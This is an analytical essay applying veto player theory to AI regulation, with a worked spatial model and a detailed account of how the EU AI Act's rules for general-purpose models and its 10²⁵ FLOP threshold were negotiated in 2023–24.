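# Veto points in AI safety governance: the European Union, the United States and international bodies

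## Veto players and veto points: the theory and a worked example

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a law or policy can change, such as a president who can refuse to sign a bill or a parliamentary chamber that has to pass it. A veto point is a stage in the decision at which someone can stop the proposal. Political scientists developed both ideas in the 1990s to explain why some countries often rewrite their laws and others rarely do, even when they face the same problems and demands.

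Rules for advanced AI need the agreement of veto players. The European Union passed its AI Act, a general law on AI systems, in 2024. Bills in the US Congress and state legislatures have tried to place safety duties on AI developers, with mixed success, and diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. Supporters of such rules fear that the most capable systems could help people build weapons, or could act in ways their developers cannot control. Opponents think the duties are premature, too costly, or likely to give competitors abroad the lead. Which side prevails depends partly on the merits and public opinion, and partly on how many veto players must agree.

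### The duties in dispute

Much of the argument concerns two kinds of duty on companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

Compute reporting is a duty to tell a government about large training runs or large computing clusters. Legislators usually define "large" with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the duty applies. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to fit text or other data, and engineers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many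 different tasks, poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked for reports above 10²⁶. The model in the example falls below both thresholds, but with twice as much data it would exceed the European one and remain far below the American one. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, which makes it convenient in law, though it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

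An evaluation mandate requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, or to let others test it. Mandates vary considerably in strength. The developer may run the tests itself or have to let outsiders run them, either before or after release. A bad result may simply be recorded in a report, or it may keep the model off the market.

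### Veto points

In *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, Immergut (1990) examined why health insurance reform had different results in Switzerland, France and Sweden. In 1929 all three governments only subsidised voluntary insurance schemes. Politicians in each country then proposed similar reforms, and leading private doctors objected. By 1970 the Swiss reformers had failed to enact national health insurance, while the French had enacted it and controlled doctors' fees. The Swedes had gone furthest, putting every hospital doctor on a salary in 1969.

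Swedish doctors lost more heavily than French or Swiss doctors, although the usual explanations of professional power suggest they should have been strong. They were the scarcest of the three groups, with 1,120 inhabitants per doctor in the late 1950s, against 940 in France and 710 in Switzerland. More than 90% of them belonged to one medical association, while French doctors were split among rival organisations that enrolled perhaps 60%. Immergut traced the Swedish doctors' losses to what happened to a proposal after the government had decided on it. The Swedish Social Democrats had dependable majorities in both houses of parliament, so once the cabinet had decided, doctors had nobody left to persuade. Governments of the French Fourth Republic had no stable majority, so a lobby with allies in parliament could win concessions there. In Switzerland, opponents could force a referendum, in which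 voters could overturn what parliament had passed.

She concluded that there are "veto points within political systems and not veto groups within societies." On this account, a lobby's power comes from its access to whoever can block a decision at its most vulnerable stage, so the same lobby with the same money may be strong in one country and weak in another. All sides therefore have a reason to fight over where a decision is made. Moving an issue to a body with more favourable rules or members is called venue shifting.

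A veto point also matters only if someone is able to use it. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021), which compares health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary, argues that an opposition's ability to block reforms through veto points depends on how settled the party system is, both in the relations among parties and in their ties to voters.

### Veto players

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) shifted the focus from the stages of a decision to the actors, and compared political systems by their capacity to change policy. His later book, *Veto Players* (2002), divides these actors into institutional veto players, whom a constitution names (the president, the House and the Senate in the United States), and partisan veto players, who emerge from politics (the parties in a governing coalition).

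The theory places policies and players in a space, in the simplest case along a line. Each player has an ideal point on the line and prefers whichever of two policies lies closer to it. A handful of terms then does most of the work:

- The status quo is the law or policy in force when someone makes a proposal.
- The reversion point is what applies if the players fail to agree. It is usually the status quo, but differs from it when a deadline or an expiry date already stands in the law.
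- The winset is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the reversion point.
- The core is the set of policies that no agreed change can beat. If the law in force lies in the core, its winset is empty.
- The agenda setter is the actor who chooses which proposal the others must accept or reject.

Tsebelis mostly writes about the winset of the status quo, but concedes in a note that "default outcome" would be more exact than "status quo". The difference can matter a great deal for AI rules, because legislators often write start and expiry dates into them.

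Tsebelis's main prediction is that large changes become harder as veto players become more numerous and their preferences move further apart. But a new player whose ideal point lies between those of existing players makes change no harder, because any change that the outer players both want will also suit the one in the middle. Tsebelis calls this absorption. Counting the vetoes in a constitution can therefore mislead. For example, a second chamber controlled by the same disciplined party as the first is hardly a separate veto player.

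The theory does not imply that having many veto players is good or bad. Tsebelis (2000) remarks in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that whether people want stability or change depends on whether they like the status quo, and he says he is surprised by how often others overlook this.

### A worked example

In this example, the line runs from 0 to 10 and measures how strict a law on frontier models is. At 0 there are no duties, and at 2 there is a voluntary reporting scheme. At 4 compute reporting is compulsory, at 6 developers must also test their own models, at 8 outsiders must test them before release, and at 10 nobody may train a large model without a government licence. The numbers are invented and the spacing is arbitrary. Three veto players have their ideal points at 3, 6 and 8.

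| Ideal point | Prefers to a status quo of 2 | Prefers to a status quo of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | policies between 2 and 4 | policies below 7 |
| 6 | policies between 2 and 10 | policies between 5 and 7 |
| 8 | policies above 2 | policies between 7 and 9 |
| **All three** | **policies between 2 and 4** | **none** |

In the first case, the status quo is 2. The player at 3 is one step away from it, so she will accept any policy less than one step from 3, which means anything between 2 and 4. The other two players would accept policies well beyond 4, but any change needs her agreement. In general, when the status quo *s* lies below the lowest ideal point *L*, the winset runs from *s* to 2*L* − *s*, which in this case is 2 × 3 − 2 = 4.

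If the player at 8 sets the agenda, he proposes something just under 4. He would like outside testing before release but settles for slightly less than compulsory reporting, perhaps with a high threshold or some exemptions. The player at 6 would make the same proposal, while the player at 3 would propose 3. Control of the agenda therefore shifts the outcome by about one step on the scale, and would shift it less if the winset were smaller.

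A fourth veto player at 5 would not change the winset, because that player accepts anything between 2 and 8, which covers all of it. A fourth player at 2.5 would shrink the winset to the policies between 2 and 3. A fourth player at 1 would want a laxer law than the present one and would block any move towards a stricter one.

If the status quo is 7, the three original players cannot agree to change it, because those at 3 and 6 want a lower value and the one at 8 wants a higher one. The same is true of every status quo from 3 to 8, a range called the core.

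The decision rule matters as much as the players do. Suppose the same three decide by majority, so that any two can carry a proposal. From a status quo of 2, the players at 6 and 8 can now agree on anything up to 10, and an agenda setter at 8 gets 8. A status quo of 7, which could not be changed before, can now fall to anywhere between 5 and 7. Tsebelis points to the example of the Council, where EU member states vote. Before 1987, each national government could in practice block a measure there. The Single European Act brought in qualified majority voting, and within five years the member states had passed hundreds of measures and completed the single market.

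Reversion points can shift the result just as far. Suppose a law at 7 expires at the end of the year, leaving no duties. The three players then compare each proposal with 0, so the winset runs from 0 to 6. Renewal at 7 fails because the player at 3 is closer to 0 than to 7, but some weaker law will pass. A start date has the opposite effect. If duties at 10 take effect unless the players agree on something else, they will accept anything between 6 and 10, and even an agenda setter at 3 can bring the law down only to a little above 6.

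In the model, if all the players know each other's positions, nobody ever vetoes anything, because an agenda setter does not make a proposal that is bound to fail. Actual vetoes suggest that somebody misjudged a player's position or that one side wanted a fight.

### Who must agree

| Arena | Who proposes | Who must agree | What can get past a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | The European Commission | The European Parliament, and a qualified majority in the Council: 55% of member states with 65% of the population | Nothing, though negotiators can rewrite the text |
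| US federal law | Members of Congress, with committees deciding which bills advance | A majority in the House; in the Senate, for most bills, 60 of 100 votes to end debate and then a majority; the president, by signing | Two thirds of each chamber can override the president |
| International body working by consensus | Usually a state or the chair | Every participating state, in the sense that none objects | Nothing inside that body |
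| International body voting by majority | Usually a state or a group of states | The required majority | One state's refusal does not stop adoption, though that state may decline to be bound |

The Senate shows how a collective body fits on the line. If the 100 senators are ordered from laxest to strictest, a stricter law, which needs 60 votes, needs everyone from the 41st senator upwards. The 41st is then the pivotal voter, whose vote decides whether the bill has its majority. A laxer law needs everyone from the 1st to the 60th, so the 60th is pivotal. No bill can change a status quo that lies between those two senators' positions. In the example, one Senate could supply both the player at 3 and the player at 6. (Tsebelis says 40 senators can block a bill, but when 60 of 100 votes are needed, it takes 41.) The Council of the EU works in the same way, because a blocking minority, a group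 of member states large enough to deny the others a qualified majority, can stop a law.

An American president can veto statutes but does not write them, so Tsebelis treats Congress as the agenda setter. The European Commission cannot veto a law that Parliament and Council have passed, but under the treaties hardly any EU legislation can begin without its proposal. It loses some of its control after that, because Parliament and Council can amend the proposal. The Commission's position also affects repeal. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a hostile commentary from September 2025, lists the Commission's exclusive right to propose laws among the features of Brussels that produce regulation, and adds that officials and legislators who negotiated a law in detail will not readily dismantle it. The veto points that delay a strict law also make it harder to undo once it is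 in force, although the EU did agree in 2026 to delay parts of the Act.

American states follow the federal pattern, with a governor in the president's place. In Virginia, a general AI bill passed the state senate by 21 votes to 19 in February 2025, and *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March. Overriding the veto would have required two thirds of the 40 senators, or 27, so the bill's narrow majority left the governor able to block it alone.

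### Companies without a vote

The table includes no companies because an AI developer cannot vote in the Council or the Senate, and it cannot refuse to sign a bill. Like the doctors Immergut studied, it has to persuade someone who has a vote.

Companies ordinarily try to influence veto players by lobbying. *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, a pro-regulation opinion article in Social Europe, accuses the large technology companies of privately pressing EU decision-makers to leave advanced AI systems unregulated. Companies can also go to court, because a court that can strike down a law on constitutional grounds is, in Tsebelis's view, itself a veto player. Campaigners for stricter rules can lobby and litigate too, but companies can also threaten to leave.

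Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a sequence of moves. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies choose whether to comply or evade the rules, and the government responds to evasion by tightening enforcement or tolerating it. Finally, a company may withdraw from the market altogether, as Google did in China, a departure the scholars attribute to the censorship laws there. Delay is a milder form of withdrawal. The scholars report that Apple and Meta have held back AI products from Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, sees governments caught between the risk that companies will exploit gaps between national rules and the risk that those rules will fragment the market.

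In the worked example, a company's threat to leave works, if at all, by moving an existing veto player rather than adding a new one. Suppose the company convinces the player at 3 that compulsory reporting would lead to job losses in her region, and her ideal point moves to 2.5. The winset shrinks from the policies between 2 and 4 to those between 2 and 3. If she moves to 2, nothing can pass. The same threat would be wasted on the player at 8, because moving him to 6 would leave the winset unchanged. A company that understands the rules will therefore focus on the veto player closest to the status quo, and so will a campaigner who wants that player not to move.

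Companies can deter reforms without explicitly threatening to leave. Some political scientists argue that before the Great Depression, American state governments avoided social reforms for fear of losing businesses to other states, even when no company had opposed the reforms.

It is harder to say how far legislators should believe such threats. Leaving a large market is expensive, and companies often find it cheaper to apply the strictest rule everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which adopted the USB-C charging port worldwide after the EU required it, but they doubt that the AI Act will have the same reach. Staying out of a market also costs less than leaving one. Silicon Continent reports that an American entrepreneur with an AI teaching tool said he would not enter the European market because the Act treats software that evaluates pupils as high-risk. This is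 one man's remark, passed on by an opponent of the law, and the entrepreneur had no European business to give up.

### Objections and replies

Ganghof (2003) argues in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that much of the trouble with veto player explanations is that they are easy to construct after the event. Researchers cannot observe preferences directly. They see that a bill failed, infer that some player disliked it, and then give that dislike as the reason for the failure. They can also add players to fit the outcome. One study of pension reform found that the British government made concessions to its opponents even though it faced few formal vetoes. The study then made the theory fit by treating the British executive as several players.

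Statistical tests have the same difficulty. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, other rich countries followed, and a comparative study found that those with more than one veto player cut less. Tsebelis took this as support for his theory. But Ganghof points out that the Labour governments of Australia and New Zealand, which had no general wish to lower taxes on the rich, cut about as deeply as Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives. He argues that finance ministers had changed their minds about what high tax rates would do. If the American cut changed minds across countries, it probably also changed them among the veto players within each country, and then their number would hardly matter. Australia cut its rates even though it had an extra veto player, its Senate. Ganghof also criticises Tsebelis's own study of labour laws in Europe, where the effect loses statistical significance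 when four unusual governments are left out.

Tsebelis has a partial defence. His central claim concerns how much room there is for change, not its direction, so rough estimates of players' positions will often do. A status quo of 7 will be hard to move whether a player stands at 7.5 or at 8. The claim is also testable, at least in principle, since a sweeping law that passed against a veto player's settled wishes would count heavily against it. But the theory has a mixed record with evidence that seems to contradict it. The political scientist David Mayhew found that the United States passes about as many important laws when one party holds Congress and the presidency as when the parties share them, which seems to count against explanations based on the number of veto players. Tsebelis replies that the 60-vote rule makes every important bill depend on both parties, so government is never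 really undivided. The reply is plausible, but it is the kind of repair to the theory that makes Ganghof uneasy.

Evidence of preferences that is independent of the outcome would help. Junge and Koenig (2007) ran computer simulations of EU decision-making and found that misdescribing the players' preferences harms a model's predictions more than misdescribing the procedure. For AI rules, this evidence would come from the drafts, amendments and letters that ministers, legislators and governors produced before the decisive vote.

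Ganghof's *Strategische Uneinigkeit?* ("Strategic disagreement?") separates players who really want different policies from players who could agree but expect to gain votes by refusing, and warns that outsiders will have trouble telling them apart when voters are watching. Ganghof's 2003 article shows how such motives could enter the model. Tsebelis assumes that a player accepts any improvement, however small, but an opposition party may demand a substantial one before it lets the government claim a success. If the player at 3 used to accept policies up to a full step from her ideal point but now accepts only those within 0.6 steps, an agenda setter at 8 can get 3.6 instead of almost 4, and the winset has shrunk although nobody's view of AI has changed.

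Another objection is that a law's effects can change even when its text does not. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, calls this drift. Scholars had treated the American welfare state as a model of stability because its many veto players had stopped most attempts to cut it. Hacker showed that it still came to protect people less, because the risks they faced had changed and opponents had blocked efforts to update the programmes. Similarly, a minimum wage that is not linked to inflation loses value as prices rise. According to Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, drift is most likely where parties are polarised, veto points are numerous and the law has weak provisions for updating itself. Drift can expand a policy's reach as well as reduce it.

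A compute threshold is an obvious candidate for drift. The law will grow laxer if developers learn to get the same abilities out of less computation, because dangerous models will then fall below the fixed threshold. It will grow stricter if computation becomes so cheap that ordinary models rise above it. No legislator has to vote for either result. Drift limits what one can conclude from unchanged statutes, but it fits the theory better than it may seem to, because veto players prevent the repair. In the earlier example, with players at 3, 6 and 8, a law might start at 5 and have its effect weakened to 3.5 by changing technology. That is still inside the core, so the players cannot agree to change it. Once the effect falls to 2, they can agree to raise it, but only as far as 4, not back to 5. A clause that lets an agency adjust the threshold would avoid the problem, but would give the agency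 the choice.

### The theory applied to AI

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, applies Tsebelis's theory to a dispute over AI in the appendix to his *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He treats American military AI as a game among the government, the managers of AI organisations and their employees. The status quo was that few leading organisations worked on lethal autonomous weapons. The government and several managements wanted to change that, but many employees did not. In 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and within months Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield suggests that the government and the managers had thought they were the only two players, then discovered that the employees were a third. Using Tsebelis's factors, he finds that there were few players, but that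 their positions were far apart and the employees were fairly united. He concludes that AI workers had some success as a veto player and would probably continue to succeed if they stayed united.

This use of the theory is illuminating but loose. No constitution or contract required the employees' consent. Their power came from being hard to replace, as Belfield's own analysis of bargaining shows. It could therefore weaken as more people trained in the field, whereas a senator's vote does not depend on a shortage of qualified replacements. Immergut would more likely have called the employees a pressure group with unusually good access. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, which suggests that the employees' veto was less durable than a formal one. Belfield's case also concerns what companies agree to build, so it does not show how well the theory applies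 to legislation on reporting or testing.

Other writers on AI treat vetoes as something to design. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) draws on nuclear non-proliferation, the ethics boards that review research on human subjects, and export controls, and recommends binding powers to stop AI projects at specific decision points. This kind of veto protects a different status quo, because a review board that blocks a release keeps the model unreleased, whereas a senator who blocks a bill leaves developers free to proceed. Giving a new body this power would require a law, which all the existing veto players would have to approve first.

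*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies the idea to states. It considers AI chips that enforce rules agreed among governments, and discusses what should happen when the governments cannot agree on the next set. If every government must approve the new rules, any one of them can halt the industry, which the paper says some might welcome given the stakes. The alternative is to require only some of the approvals and to have the chips fall back on a stricter baseline when the current rules expire. A state that disliked the new rules could then keep to the baseline, which would still allow small computations. The baseline is a reversion point in the technical sense, but the paper says major states would probably refuse any arrangement that might shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

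## The 2023 fight over general-purpose models in the EU AI Act

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed to regulate AI according to its uses. The draft AI Act banned a few uses, placed detailed duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. General-purpose models, then usually called foundation models, did not fit this scheme well. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, notes that the draft did not precisely address them.

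Under the EU's ordinary procedure, Parliament and the Council each settle a position on the Commission's proposal, then negotiate a common text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. The Council settled its position first. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), its members adopted it unanimously in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They preferred to start with light rules for general-purpose AI and allow stricter ones once the Commission had studied the matter.

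Parliament voted on its own position in June 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, and its members wanted much more regulation. Their proposed Article 28b covered foundation models of any size. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test their models during development, check the quality of their training data, write technical documentation and register each model in an EU database. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

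### Two tiers and a walkout

One compromise was to place light requirements on all developers and stricter ones on the few with the most powerful models. The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed such a scheme in its blueprint *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), dated 27 September. Within a week the Commission orally suggested one at a trilogue, according to press reports relayed in Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). All developers would follow practices such as documentation and testing, and the makers of the strongest models might also face evaluations or third-party audits. Genna thinks the Commission borrowed the idea from the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on very large online platforms.

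Spain held the Council's rotating presidency, so its diplomats negotiated on behalf of the member states. On 17 October they circulated a list of possible compromises, the Brussels news site Euractiv reported, and negotiators made some progress at the trilogue on 24 October. On 7 November the Spanish diplomats circulated draft duties for "high-impact" models. Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, replied the next day with initial criteria for which models counted as high-impact, Euractiv reported.

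The plan then collapsed within two days. On 9 November national officials met in the Council's telecommunications working party, and some of them objected to any rules for foundation models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that Parliament's team walked out of a technical meeting the next day because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as he left the room he would have put the Act's chances at 0% or 10%, but he was back to 50% a few days later.

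On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Under the terms reported in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, developers would publish a technical sheet on each model, with its intended uses and the results of any bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines, and companies would face sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code. The code would be mandatory only for companies that chose to sign it, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*.

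The three governments argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications, so the law should regulate those. TechInformed reported that they also objected to "un-tested norms". Supporters of binding rules answered that some flaws arise when a developer builds the model. The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* argued that a small company building a product on top of the model may be unable to fix those flaws, yet would carry the legal burden. Voss replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was already asking for. If he was right, much of the dispute was about whether anyone could punish a developer who ignored the standards.

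### Could three large states block the Act?

A qualified majority in the Council needs states with 65% of the EU's population, so opponents with more than 35% can block a law, but only if there are at least four of them. The population requirement does not apply when fewer than four states vote against, according to *Qualified majority*, an official guide from the Council of the EU.

Germany, France and Italy could not have blocked the Act on their own, because a blocking minority in the Council needs at least four states. GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* (2023) was therefore wrong to suggest that the three could form one. Any fourth state would have been enough, even Malta with 0.12% of the EU's population. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022) gives the 2023 population shares as 18.59% for Germany, 15.16% for France and 13.32% for Italy,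 or 47.07% together. The other 24 states could have outvoted them with less than 53% of the population, although a qualified majority normally requires 65%.

The shares had barely changed when the Council took its decisive vote in February 2024. The table uses figures from the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023). It includes Austria because journalists reported that it had reservations, and Slovakia because it recorded a statement at the vote.

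| States opposing | Share of EU population | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 47.08% | No, one state too few |
| Germany, France, Italy, Austria | 49.10% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Austria | 30.38% | No, on both counts |
| France, Italy, Austria, Slovakia | 31.59% | No, too few people |

Germany's position was therefore decisive. The sceptics needed one small ally if Germany sided with them, but without it even the four states in the last row would have needed another country at least as large as the Netherlands, or two smaller ones.

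The three could plausibly have found a fourth opponent in November 2023, and an abstention would have been enough, because it counts as a vote against. On 21 November Table.Media judged that statutory rules for foundation models had no prospect of a qualified majority. The three also had a weaker right, which could only have delayed a vote. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 13 December 2007* (2007) lets states with 55% of the population needed for a blocking minority require the Council to keep discussing a text and look for a solution. That threshold is 0.55 × 35%, or about 19% of the EU's population, which Germany and France alone easily exceeded. The three do not seem to have used this right.

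The Council's preference for consensus gave the three governments more influence than its voting rules did. Novak, Rozenberg and Bendjaballah (2020), in *Enduring consensus*, combined a database of EU laws from 1996 to 2019 with 99 interviews and found that governments still tried hard to avoid open defeats. Even in 2019, when contested votes were unusually common, every state except Britain supported 72% of the laws adopted by qualified majority. Presidencies count broad agreement as a success, so Spain had reason not to overrule the EU's three largest economies on a flagship law. But the preference for consensus does not give each state a veto. The Jacques Delors Institute (2018) found that negotiators mainly try to establish whether a blocking minority exists, and that the presidency moves to adopt a text once it sees none.

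All sides were also short of time, because voters would elect a new Parliament in June 2024 and a new Commission would follow. Tudorache called the trilogue of 6 December "the last date". No law was about to expire, so the reversion point if talks failed was the status quo, with no AI Act and a risk that the next Parliament would want a different one. That prospect was worst for those who most wanted the Act, and Benifei said openly that Parliament felt "the urge to come to an agreement". The three governments also had some interest in passing an Act, since they had voted for the Council's version a year earlier.

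### Lobbying in Paris, Berlin and Brussels

Cédric O, President Macron's digital minister until 2022, co-founded the French start-up Mistral in the spring of 2023. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, reports that O led the company's lobbying. The German government championed Aleph Alpha, a German developer with funding from SAP and Bosch. Meyer also reports that European industry in general lobbied hard against rules for foundation models.

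American companies also lobbied in Brussels. In an October 2023 paper, put online by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, Google (2023) discussed how the Council and Parliament could agree on a tiered approach. It wanted the Act to state the objective, and voluntary codes or similar forums to decide which models to include, how to assess risks and what developers should do about them. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), a hostile article by Jascha Bareis, describes a wider campaign by technology firms, trade associations and corporate think tanks. Bareis cites a 2021 estimate that the industry spent more than €97 million a year, but this covers all its lobbying of EU institutions and predates the dispute.

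The groups on the other side had less money, but there were many of them. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models and itself supported binding requirements, lists the Future of Life Institute, Open Future, AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Europe's creative industries among the other supporters. Their motives differed. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, while writers, musicians and publishers mainly wanted to know whose work had been used to train the models. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, argued with O in public and said that former ministers should stay out of politics related to their old portfolios.

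Several of these appeals were addressed to the governments that were holding out. In Amnesty International's *EU* (2023), Secretary General Agnès Callamard urged France, Germany and Italy by name not to give in to the industry's claims. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that a weakened or failed Act would be a "historic failure". Parliament already agreed with the campaigners, so they had little to gain by lobbying it. Both companies and campaigners concentrated on the governments closest to the status quo, because those governments would decide how strict the law could be.

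It is harder to establish whether the lobbying changed anyone's mind. Bareis writes that the three governments acted under pressure from Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The timing fits, because France had accepted the Council's position before Mistral existed. But a government that hopes to build up a national AI industry may oppose costly rules without being lobbied, and the meetings and papers on record are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Italy fits Bareis's account less well, since it signed the joint paper without having a leading AI start-up to protect. Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the talks for Euractiv, reports that within the French government the culture ministry, which looks after rights holders, disagreed with the economy ministry's criticism of the Act. The creative industries therefore had an ally inside the most sceptical government, though their influence on that ministry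 is also an inference.

### The December deal and the last objections

In late November the Commission offered a compromise text that dropped the term "foundation models". It would require makers of particularly powerful general-purpose models to document them and accept official monitoring. Meyer considered these requirements weak compared with Parliament's demands. Table.Media reported that when the member states' ambassadors discussed the matter on 1 December, France still insisted on what it now called "regulated self-regulation", while others were somewhat more flexible.

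The final trilogue began on 6 December. After 22 hours the negotiators had provisionally agreed on rules for general-purpose models, with transparency requirements for all of them and further duties for the most powerful. Another long session followed, mostly about police use of AI, such as facial recognition in public places. The negotiators announced a deal on the whole Act on 8 December.

Paris, Berlin and Rome were unenthusiastic about the agreement, according to Bertuzzi. Belgium took over the presidency in January 2024, refused to make significant changes, and asked the member states to accept or reject the text. France tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and find enough opponents to win concessions or even defeat the agreement. Much depended on Germany, where the Social Democrats and Greens supported the text but the Free Democrats, the smallest party in the coalition, did not. By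 convention, a German government whose parties disagree abstains in the Council. The Free Democrats could therefore have added Germany's 18.72% of the EU's population to the opposition without persuading either of their partners. In Tsebelis's terms, they were a partisan veto player inside a member state. Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024) reported on 29 January that the Chancellery had stepped in and that other countries were waiting for Germany to decide.

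The next day Volker Wissing, the Free Democrat who ran the digital ministry, gave way and spoke of "an acceptable compromise". The reported reasons had little to do with the largest models. Wissing said he had won relief for small and medium-sized businesses, according to The Star's *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act* (2024). His spokesman mentioned a request that the Commission clarify how the Act applied to medical devices, according to IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*. Bertuzzi's simpler explanation is that Wissing was isolated in the cabinet.

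Italy, which was chairing the G7 and wanted to avoid a public dispute, also decided not to oppose the Act. That left France with too few allies to block it, and the ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024. The habit of consensus that had helped the three governments in November now worked against France. Novak and colleagues had heard of similar cases in their interviews, where a state that finds itself alone joins the majority to avoid looking like a loser.

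France obtained a regular update of the threshold for systemic risk and a mention of trade secrets in the Act's preamble, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. An official at the economy ministry said the French position had become favourable "because we have been heard". Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, and ministers formally adopted it in May.

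### What survived

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | All foundation models | All, in a single category | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those posing systemic risk |
| **Documentation** | Compulsory | Technical sheets under a code | Compulsory, but lighter for most open-source models |
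| **Testing and reducing risks** | Compulsory for all | No binding duty | Compulsory for systemic-risk models only |
| **Copyright** | Summary of protected training material | No binding duty | Copyright policy and summary of training content |
| **Role of codes** | Minor | Central, in place of legal duties | A way to show compliance with legal duties |
| **Penalties** | Fines | Only after repeated breaches | Fines |

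Parliament secured legally binding duties that the Commission can enforce, but many of them apply to fewer developers than it wanted. Most developers have to produce documentation, adopt a copyright policy and describe their training data. Only those with systemic-risk models have to evaluate them, try to make them misbehave (adversarial testing), reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft. These developers must also report serious incidents, which Parliament's article had not required.

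Outside scrutiny also shrank. In October the Commission had raised the possibility of third-party audits, and in November the Spanish presidency's approach included external reviews after release. The final Act lets developers do the testing themselves, so its evaluation mandate is of the weaker kind described earlier.

The three governments failed to replace law with codes, but the Act still gives codes a large role. A developer can show that it meets its duties by following an approved code of practice, and companies help draft these codes. The arrangement resembles Google's October proposal that the Act state objectives and leave the details to codes. The resemblance is weak evidence that Google caused it, since Benifei himself had suggested in November that the new AI Office could settle some details later because the negotiators were short of time.

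### How 10²⁵ entered the Act

Parliament's June 2023 version applied to every foundation model, so a compute threshold became necessary only when the tiers were introduced. The Digital Services Act sorts platforms by their number of users, but as Genna points out, the market for AI models was too new to offer a measure as settled as that. On 30 October, while the Spanish presidency was working on its draft, President Biden signed the executive order that called for reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Tudorache and Benifei circulated their criteria nine days later, and the December deal included a threshold of 10²⁵. The negotiators met in private, and it remains unclear who first suggested the figure or whether the American order influenced it.

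A threshold of 10²⁶ would probably have left the upper tier empty when the Act passed, whereas 10²⁵ took in a handful of models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reports that by July 2024 one developer had officially disclosed a model above the threshold, Inflection-2, and that outside estimates put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above it too. All four came from American companies. The threshold therefore spared Mistral and Aleph Alpha the heavier duties at first, which suited the French and German governments, though nothing on record shows that anyone chose the number for that purpose.

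The threshold would not spare them for long if they kept up with their competitors. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolates from past growth and projects between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Some of these may fall outside the Act, for example because they only generate images. A fixed threshold therefore makes the law stricter over time, which explains why France cared about regular updates. The threshold is also only a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below it or exempt one above it, and can change the number without a new law.

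### Does the result fit the theory?

On the scale from the worked example, the joint paper of November 2023 belongs at about 2 (a voluntary scheme) and Parliament's position at about 7 (between compulsory self-testing and compulsory outside testing). The final Act is near 4 for most models and near 6 for the largest. Both values fall between the two positions, as the theory requires, but almost any compromise would too, so the result is only weak evidence for the theory.

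The upper limit is a harder test. If the sceptical governments' ideal point was 2 and the alternative to a deal was no Act, at 0, they should have accepted nothing above 4. The duties on ordinary models fall just within that limit, but those on the largest models exceed it. If the governments' ideal point was 3, they would have accepted anything up to 6, which just covers the whole Act.

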